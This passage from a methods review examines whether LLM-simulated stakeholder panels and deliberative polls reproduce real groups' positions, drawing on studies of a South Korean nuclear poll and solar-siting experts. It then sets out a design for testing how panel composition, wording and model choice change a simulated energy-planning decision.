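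Adding a life story to the demographic details did not narrow the gap. GPT-6 Sol's average gap was 41 points with no persona, 30 with demographic details alone and 31 with the life story as well. The personas were also too alike. On three of the environmental questions, asked in their original format, two personas of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. If stakeholder personas are as alike, a second NGO seat would mostly repeat the first NGO's views, whereas two real environmental groups might disagree about wind farms.

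The real event was a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after it studied the materials, and after a three-day session. For each model, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from real respondents' records, which gave age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. In a control, each agent wrote its three statements without seeing anyone else's.

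The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47% | 41% | 44% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70% | 63% | 45% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43% | 39% | 49% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 29% | 34% | 31% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51% | 35% | 37% | 46% |
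| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89% | 61% | 43% | 49% |

The real panel favoured resuming construction throughout, but all six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting it. All six models correctly stated the real recommendation when the researchers asked for it directly, so ignorance of the outcome doesn't explain the error. Discussion doesn't explain much of it either, because the agents that wrote alone ended within 9 points of those that debated.

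The real session offered much more than the simulation, including expert presentations, moderators and time for questions. The session's steady 59% also excludes the undecided, who fell from 36% of the panel at the start to 3% at the end. Many people therefore made up their minds without changing the balance, and the simulation might miss this even if it had produced the right percentage.

The agents' responses to an argument also depended heavily on who had supposedly made it. Jang and colleagues gave each agent an argument against its own position and varied only the stated source. GPT-6 Sol agents switched sides 75% of the time when the argument had no source, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, 18% when it was attributed to another participant, and 93% when it was presented as the agent's own previous statement. The study has no human figures for this test, but a panel is a doubtful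 model of persuasion if an argument becomes so much less persuasive when attributed to another member.

The models did far better in the poll than in the general surveys at identifying which of two groups was more supportive. The researchers tested them on 21 pairs of groups, defined by sex, age, region or party, whose support had differed by more than five points in the real first survey. Each model ranked between 17 and 21 of the pairs correctly. They may have done better in the poll because the records included party and nuclear power is a familiar political dispute.

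Industry and environmental groups also have a familiar dispute over energy, so their personas may well differ in the right direction. The size of the difference is less certain, because the simulated groups' support in the poll was still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

### Comparisons with experts

The closest check on criterion weights is *Large language models as virtual experts* (Memduhoğlu, Fulman and colleagues, 2026). It compared the weights that six models and ten regional experts gave to 14 criteria for siting solar power plants, covering solar resources, terrain, environmental constraints and infrastructure. With the best set-up, the models' weights correlated at 0.838 with the experts' consensus, close to the level at which experts typically agree with one another. Prompts that assigned roles on an expert panel worked better than prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning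 or gave little context.

That is the strongest result in favour of simulated weights, and it suggests a model can produce a sensible first draft for a well-studied technical problem. But 0.838 is the score of the best set-up, and an organiser without ten experts to compare against wouldn't know which set-up that was. The models also gave too little weight to terrain and too much to infrastructure. The correlation can be high despite errors like these, which would be enough to change the chosen site in a close decision.

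The models were also compared with a single expert consensus, so a model that gave the same reasonable weights in every role would score just as well. Memduhoğlu and colleagues therefore show that models can come close to the middle of an expert group, but not that they can reproduce the differences between groups that disagree, which a test of panel composition requires.

Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, surveyed six people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Six models then answered the same questions as personas with matching jobs and backgrounds, ten times each. The personas' answers had little in common with the real people's, and the overall similarity score was zero in most cases.

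Some of that failure was unavoidable, because the real experts disagreed with one another and several questions asked how much their own workplaces used AI, which nobody could work out from a job title. Most of the models were also old by late 2026, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 3B. The pattern of the errors is more useful than the score, because it shows that the personas tended to give moderate answers that sounded like general best practice, while the experts' answers varied and sometimes conflicted.

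Giarimpampa and colleagues also asked the models to reproduce the results of an industry survey for each year from 2017 to 2025, except 2020. Repeated runs of the same model gave very similar results, but none of the models tracked how practitioners' answers changed over time. A stakeholder persona might have the same problem. A real manufacturers' association may change its position after a jump in gas prices, while the persona keeps expressing the position most common in the model's training data.

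### Personas built from meeting records

If short descriptions leave out too much, researchers can instead train each persona on what a real participant has said. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, did this with public Zoom recordings of a US appeals court, a Virginia school board and a district council in New Zealand. Their software identified speakers by reading the name on the highlighted video tile, which produced 1.72 million words of transcript with each turn attributed to a speaker. They also labelled the purpose of each turn, such as proposing a motion or asking for clarification, and trained three open models to speak as the participants.

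A classifier built for each speaker measured the resemblance by judging whether a statement sounded like that person. Personas that relied on prompts alone passed 26% to 38% of the time, and the trained ones passed 51% to 61%. In a separate test, readers saw a short real excerpt beside a simulated one and picked out the real one 45.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

This is a large improvement in how the personas speak, but it is little evidence of what they would decide. Training didn't consistently make the personas' votes match the positions they had taken in discussion, and Merrill and Srivastava leave stronger tests of decisions to future work. The trained personas were also not very distinct. Another classifier, asked to pick the speaker from everyone in the setting, chose the intended person at most a third of the time. Being distinct matters more than sounding natural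 in an experiment that swaps panel members in and out.

The Korean poll shows another risk of using records. When Jang and colleagues told each agent which side its real counterpart had initially taken, the final results moved closer to the real panel's, mostly because agents took the side they were given. If the record contains a union's position on one power line, the persona may repeat it correctly without being able to work out the union's position on the next one. Researchers can also use records to test for this by training a persona on a group's older statements and comparing its answers with newer statements that the model was not trained on.

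Energy planners would need suitable records. Public comments could provide these for American organisations that often write to agencies. But many stakeholder panels meet in private, and a group that has never taken part in anything similar has left no records to learn from.

### Listing arguments instead of predicting positions

Defenders of simulated panels can accept most of this and still argue that a panel can help a planner prepare for the real consultation by showing which arguments are likely to come up, even if it doesn't predict what a union will decide. Jang and colleagues suggest this role for simulated deliberation, and Giarimpampa and colleagues similarly recommend synthetic experts for trying out questionnaires and generating hypotheses.

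In the Korean policy debates, the average agent went from 2.3 distinct reasons in its first statement to 4.1 by the end, and 76% of agents gave reasons for both sides. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test whether real people would give the same reasons, because their surveys recorded opinions and not arguments.

*DOCKET* did record arguments, so it allows a rough test. With seven personas, GPT-5 anticipated 60% of the human claims on an average docket. That list would help a planner before a consultation opens, but the planner would have to read about 166 claims, of which about a fifth match something a commenter said. Some of the others may be good points that no commenter raised.

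The 60% figure probably overstates how well the method works for contested policies. It is an average that weights every docket equally, and models write about the same number of claims whether a proposal has attracted three human claims or several thousand, so on a large docket they can cover only a small part of what people said. GPT-5 mini's claims are also short on values and first-hand experience, which suggests that the list will be weakest on what planners are least able to supply themselves. An engineer can guess that someone will call a deadline unclear, but may not know that a proposed route crosses the field where a village holds its fair.

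So the defence works for a planner who wants a checklist and treats it as incomplete, but it doesn't show that a planner can learn from changes in the panel's make-up. Since a persona's points match its own group's only slightly better than chance, an argument that appears when the union persona joins can't be attributed to unions. A planner who only wants arguments also has no reason to swap members, and would do better to run every persona and pool the results.

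## How to test a policy against different panels

A planner who wants to know whether a panel's membership affects the decision needs a composition test, and the experiments so far show fairly clearly how to build one. The invented grid example, in which industry favours plan A and NGOs favour plan B, is enough to show the design.

### Setting up the panels

The organiser first fixes the two plans, the three criteria and the score matrix, using scores from engineers instead of the panel. The organiser can then predict every panel's result with a spreadsheet. The chair, the decision rule and the discussion format also stay the same. If experts brief the panel, each run should replay the same saved briefing, as in the surgical study.

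The organiser then runs every split of the seats, from ten industry members to ten NGOs, which makes eleven panels. Testing only the two extremes would show that membership can matter, but not how many seats it takes. With results from the whole range, the organiser can fit a curve for the probability p that a panel with NGO share x chooses B:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,x$$

The slope b measures how strongly the choice depends on membership. The panel is equally likely to choose either plan at x = −a/b. The spreadsheet predicts that this point is at about 0.48. If it is at 0.76 instead, that would suggest that the personas have drifted halfway to the model default.

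Two kinds of control panel help to explain a shift. A panel of ten members without personas shows what the model chooses by default. A panel with irrelevant personas, such as a dentists' association or a chess federation, separates the effect of removing industry from the effect of adding an NGO. If dentists in the industry seats move the choice towards B as much as NGOs do, the change came from losing industry. Swapping the dentists for the chess federation should change nothing, so any shift there shows the effect of changing a name alone. The irrelevant prompts should match the others in length and tone, because more talkative agents had more influence in the budget experiment.

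Each persona gives its weights privately before and after the discussion, and then the panel chooses. If the private weights of industry and NGO personas hardly differ, the persona prompts have failed and the later steps can't fix them. If the weights differ but the choice never changes, the organiser should look at the discussion, the decision rule or the margin between the plans.

### How many runs

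Suppose one panel chooses B half the time and another chooses it 70% of the time. By the usual standard, a test should report a difference in only 5% of cases where there is none, and should catch a real difference of the expected size in 80% of cases. The number of runs each panel needs is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

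where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two probabilities and $\bar p$ is their average. With 0.5 and 0.7, the top of the fraction is about 3.72 and the bottom is 0.04, so each panel needs about 93 runs. The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| Chance of choosing B on the two panels | Runs per panel |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 388 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 50% and 80% | 39 |
| 50% and 90% | 20 |

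Cho and Wu used ten runs per panel. With that number, even a jump from 50% to 100% would fall slightly short of this standard, although their cost measures provide more information per run than a choice between two plans.

Running each of the eleven panels 93 times takes 1,023 runs. If each of the ten members answers five times per run, that is about 51,000 requests to the model. The curve uses all the runs together, so an organiser who only wants the overall trend needs far fewer runs.

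Repeating one prompt 93 times gives a precise estimate for that prompt only. Suppose the swap raises B's chances by 20 points on average, but the effect varies between equally reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 15 points. An estimate from one wording then has a standard error of about 7 points as a measure of the effect for that wording, but about 17 points as a measure of the average effect across wordings. Using ten wordings with nine runs each reduces the second figure to about 9 points, with slightly fewer runs in total. Every panel should use the same ten wordings, so that a phrase that favours B under every panel cancels out of the comparison.

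*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same problem when language models grade other models' answers. In a safety benchmark, using three wordings and three grading models reduced the standard error by 49% but took nine times as many requests. Using five wordings with eight repeats each took 120 times as many requests and reduced the error by only another 5%. Repeats probably matter more for a stakeholder panel, because the benchmark averages over 141 items and the panel makes one decision. Messing recommends running a small pilot that varies everything and then spending the budget on the factors that cause the most variation, which would suit a panel too.

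### Wording, labels and order

A German simulation illustrates how rewording can affect a policy question. In *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents*, Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues (2026) turned 514 survey respondents into personas played by GPT-4o mini. Over 16 simulated quarters, the personas rated from 1 to 6 how far they would support a party that wanted to stop approving new combustion-engine cars from 2035. The researchers wrote the prompts in German and in English, and opened each persona with either a neutral summary or a climate-forward one, which stressed climate concern and trust in the government's climate policy.

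Average support rose similarly in all four versions when the simulation contained no outside events. The versions differed more when the researchers added news such as a sharp rise in electricity prices. Individual personas moved more than the averages suggest. With English prompts and no events, one persona's support stayed at 6 throughout when its summary was climate-forward, but dropped to 4 in the third round when the summary was neutral. With German prompts, the same persona's support stayed high even with the neutral summary.

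The tone of the summary also had opposite effects in the two languages. Without events, the neutral version led more personas to give the highest level of support in German and fewer in English. An organiser therefore can't correct for a slanted summary with a fixed adjustment. Torkayesh and colleagues set the model's randomness to its minimum but did not measure the randomness that remained, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

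Changes to a prompt that leave its meaning the same can still change a model's answers. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave 13 small models two personality questionnaires. They crossed five personas with five equivalent versions each of the persona's wording, the task instruction, the question and the answer symbols (such as 1 to 5, I to V or A to E). In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols changed the answers more than rewording the persona did. For many questions, the four kinds of change together explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of persona did.

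The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, and the personas may have included too little about personality to determine the answers. Still, the result gives an organiser a reason to vary more than the persona prompts. The organiser should list plan A first in half the runs on each panel, and in some runs should label the plans 1 and 2 or give them neutral names.

The test should also vary the model. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) rotated the models in a simulated social network so that each persona ran on different ones. With four models in the network, the model behind an account explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post, and the persona explained 5.6%. Comments measure attention rather than influence over a decision, but the result is another reason to rotate models through the panel's seats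 or repeat the whole test on another model.

### Reporting where the variation comes from

After these runs, the organiser can estimate how much of the variation in the outcome comes from panel composition, wording, model and chance. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses a simple version of this approach. It repeats one prompt ten times to measure chance, then tries 30 wordings with the randomness turned down to measure the effect of wording. It also treats repeated refusals as missing data, since a model that never answers would otherwise look perfectly stable.

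That design changes one thing at a time, so it can't show whether wording changes the effect of composition. Suppose NGO-heavy panels choose B 80% of the time and industry-heavy panels 20% of the time under one wording, and the figures reverse under another. Averaged over the two wordings, both kinds of panel choose B 50% of the time, so composition appears to have no effect even though it makes a 60-point difference under each wording. To detect this, the organiser has to run every panel with every wording and report how composition and wording interact, separately from the average effect of each.

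Published shares vary so much that they offer little guidance on what to expect. *Stable Personas* (2026) varied how strongly simulated people showed symptoms of ADHD. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) measured how much of the output depended on chance, but used no personas.

| Outcome | Persona | Prompt | Model | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
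| ADHD symptoms, self-reported | 92.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% | – |
| ADHD symptoms, rated by observers | 89.5% | 0.6% | 2.6% | – |
| Originality in creative tasks | – | 36.4% | 40.9% | 10.6% |
| Fluency in creative tasks | – | 4.2% | 51.3% | 33.7% |
| Comments per post, four models | 5.6% | – | 31.7% | – |

The ADHD result is weaker support for personas than it seems, because those personas ranged from low to high on the trait the questionnaire measured. An organiser could get a similar figure by comparing a panel of ten industry members with a panel of ten NGOs, and a much smaller one by comparing panels with four and five NGO seats. Noise also affects the shares. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) points out that a model with more scattered outputs will show a smaller prompt effect on this kind of measure, even if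 the prompt moves its answers just as far.

When the model chooses between two plans, the share of variation explained by panel composition can make an important effect look trivial. If the model chooses B in 50% of runs with one panel and 70% with another, composition explains only about 4% of the variation between single runs, because each run can only produce A or B. The report should therefore also give the probability of each choice with each panel and the margin between the plans.

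### Letting the panel set the scores and criteria

The fixed version leaves out much of what Ross and Ross's panel decides, but the organiser can put those decisions back one at a time. In the first extra set of runs, the panel scores the plans but keeps the fixed criteria. In the second, the organiser fixes the scores again and lets the panel choose its criteria from a longer list, with engineers having already scored the plans on each one. In a third, the panel could choose the shortlist.

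Comparing the flip points shows which step produces the effect. In the grid example, a lower acceptance score for plan A cut the number of NGO seats that B needed from five to four. If that happened in the test, the organiser could apply the original weights to the new scores and check whether the spreadsheet also gives four. A different number would mean that the argument over scores had changed the weights too.

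A last set of runs lets every part vary at once. The combined effect may be larger than the sum of the separate effects, because a panel that lists local acceptance as a criterion also gets to argue about its score. These runs resemble the original workshop, but the organiser now knows which parts depend on the panel's members.

### Writing the personas

Having a language model write the persona prompts can skew a panel's answers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with about a million simulated Americans in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*. Their simplest personas contained only census details, such as age, sex, race and state. Models added increasing amounts of text to the others, up to a free-form life story. The more text the models wrote, the further the simulated 2024 presidential vote moved from the real one, until the Democrats won every state. Personas with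 more model-written detail also more often preferred an expensive green car to a cheaper one that was worse for the environment.

The free-form descriptions were full of words like "love", "proud" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. If a model writes an industry persona in the same way, it may produce a manufacturer who cares deeply about the climate, which would make the panel look more agreeable than it should. It would be better to base the persona on real position papers. The bias differs between models, though, and one that the researchers tried leaned to the right.

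How much detail helps also depends on what the persona has to do. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of building personas on 30 tests from human studies, scoring each from 0 to 100 on how well the simulation matched people. Personas written for the specific situation reproduced behaviour best, scoring 58.6 against 56.7 for the next best. But they reproduced attitudes worst, scoring 54.5 against 71.9 for personas that described only a general outlook on security and privacy.

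One question was how often people shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. Of 759 situation-specific personas, 754 gave the highest answer, compared with 461 of the personas with a general outlook, many of whom mentioned obstacles such as not owning a shredder. But the situation-specific personas did better in an experiment on whether people give false details to a website. All 100 gave false details when the site had no link to a privacy policy, and only 21 did when it had one, which was close to the human pattern. Nearly all the general personas gave false details either way.

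Criterion weights resemble attitudes, and choosing a pathway resembles behaviour. A persona written around the grid dispute might therefore make more realistic choices but give weights that are too extreme. The gain in behaviour averaged under two points and varied between models, so an organiser should try both kinds of persona.

### When one label covers a divided group

"Industry" could mean a steelmaker that wants cheap power or a turbine manufacturer that wants more wind farms. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) warns that broad labels lead models to give answers that are too consistent and hide disagreement within a group. More detailed prompts may not solve this. Of nine studies in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) that measured how much simulated people varied, only two found about as much variation as among real people. How researchers built the personas didn't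 explain the difference.

In a Dutch study, *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents*, Xia, Horian and colleagues (2026) split the label "tenant" into narrower profiles. They used survey data from 1,068 tenants to simulate reactions to energy renovations, and gave each tenant one of seven profiles for what might deter them and one of five for what they might gain. Some tenants fear higher rent, for example, while others are confident and ready to accept the work. These profiles made the simulated answers more accurate than demographic details alone did.

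Few organisers will have a survey of every sector, but they can write two or three industry personas from the published positions of different companies and run the test with each. If replacing a steelmaker with a turbine manufacturer changes the decision as much as replacing either company with an NGO does, a result from one company's persona is weak evidence about industry as a whole.

### Who chooses the seats

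Someone first has to decide which groups are on the list. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) discusses a well-known scheme by Mitchell and colleagues, which ranks stakeholders by legitimacy, power and urgency. A village on the route of a transmission line has a legitimate and urgent claim but may have little power, while an investor may have power but little urgency. People whose claims are urgent, but who have neither legitimacy nor power, get low priority. Under this scheme, the organiser has to explain why each group has a seat, but the scheme doesn't settle how many seats each kind of claim should get.

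Giving every group one seat is also a choice. Spangher and colleagues weighted their seven personas equally to make the results easier to interpret, rather than to match the real population of commenters. The law-firm persona still counted for more in the pooled results because it tended to write 15 to 30 claims per docket, compared with 10 to 20 for the individual and advocacy personas.

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, argue that affected communities should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes and the assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the simulation. They say that asking communities to comment on finished results is not enough, because the important choices have already been made by then. For a stakeholder panel, this could be as simple as asking the union to correct the union persona. The union might write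 itself a tougher negotiating position than it holds, so the panel is worth running with both the original and the corrected persona.

### Searching for a favourable panel

A sponsor who wants plan A approved can choose from many panels. Ten kinds of persona can fill ten seats in 92,378 ways if any kind can hold several seats, and the sponsor can also vary each panel's wording, model and rules. If each panel picks plan A in one run out of ten, a sponsor who tries 20 panels once each has an 88% chance of getting plan A at least once by chance.

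No study has tried this with stakeholder panels, but studies in neighbouring fields show how much results can vary with the setup. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) repeated a well-known simulation of American voters with 66 defensible combinations of model, settings, prompt format and background information. Among the 53 that produced enough usable answers, the correlation with the pattern in the human data ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Messing cites Baumann and colleagues (2025), who looked at studies that use language models to label text and found that a malicious researcher could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects by choosing the right model and prompt.

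Cummins also shows why picking the most realistic set-up isn't enough. In a second dataset of 85 people, the best of 252 set-ups matched the correlation between two attitude scales with an error of 0.003 in one half of the sample but 0.381 in the other. The voter simulation, with 500 people, held up much better (0.88 in the first half and 0.80 in the second). Small samples explain part of the failure, as even human data from one half of the smaller dataset predicted the other half about as badly as a typical simulation did. Still, most stakeholder panels would have far fewer than 85 real organisations to compare with.

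Cummins recommends that researchers register the purpose, the human benchmark and the measure of success in advance, then publish the results from every reasonable set-up. For a panel, the registration would list the seats, persona prompts, models, decision rule and number of runs. Registration doesn't stop a sponsor from trying many set-ups in private and registering the one that gives the result it wants. An outsider or an opponent of the plan could make that harder by choosing some of the wordings and models after the registration.

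Luo and colleagues say that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation. They want the official record to name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who checked it, and they want affected people to have a formal way to contest the result. They also worry that an accurate panel could show a developer which small concession would split the opposition, without the developer talking to the opponents.

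### Exploration or evidence

A simulation that makes no predictions can do more than list likely arguments. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, 2025) describes a year of work with a university's emergency preparedness team. The simulations influenced volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure planning, although they did not serve as forecasts. Starting with scenarios the planners could verify helped build trust, and early versions drew out knowledge the planners had never written down.

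A stakeholder panel could serve a similar purpose. If adding an NGO changes the result only when the panel can reopen the scores, the ministry learns that it should settle the evidence on local acceptance before the real meeting. Cho and Wu likewise describe their bus meetings as a tool for sensitivity analysis, not a copy of real ones. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) is stricter, saying its simulated stakeholders should only give people ideas before a consultation and never replace their participation.

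Luo and colleagues warn that even a provisional simulation can gain authority once it enters the policy record, where later work may treat it as a baseline. It can also make a political disagreement look like a technical one, which favours whoever understands the model. A minister who says that a plan "survived 50 different panels" will sound as if 50 groups had approved it. Cummins makes the more practical objection that a careful simulation takes so much work, and so much human data to check, that researchers might do better to ask people instead.

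One compromise is to take the weights for each criterion from real people and simulate only the process. *A Role-Based Multi-Agent Model for Climate Adaptation Deliberation Across Living Labs* (Gürcan, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this kind for local climate projects. Stakeholders compare criteria in pairs at a workshop, and the researchers turn the answers into approximate weights. Fixed rules govern how information spreads, how positions shift and how the decision-makers choose, so users can change the stakeholders without changing the rules. The researchers have not yet validated the model against real decisions.

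Taking the weights from a workshop would remove much of the doubt about persona prompts and leave a sponsor less to adjust. Running the workshop would bring back some of the expense that simulation was meant to avoid, although one workshop could supply weights for any number of simulated panels. The organiser would still have to invent weights for groups that did not attend, and would have no way to check them.
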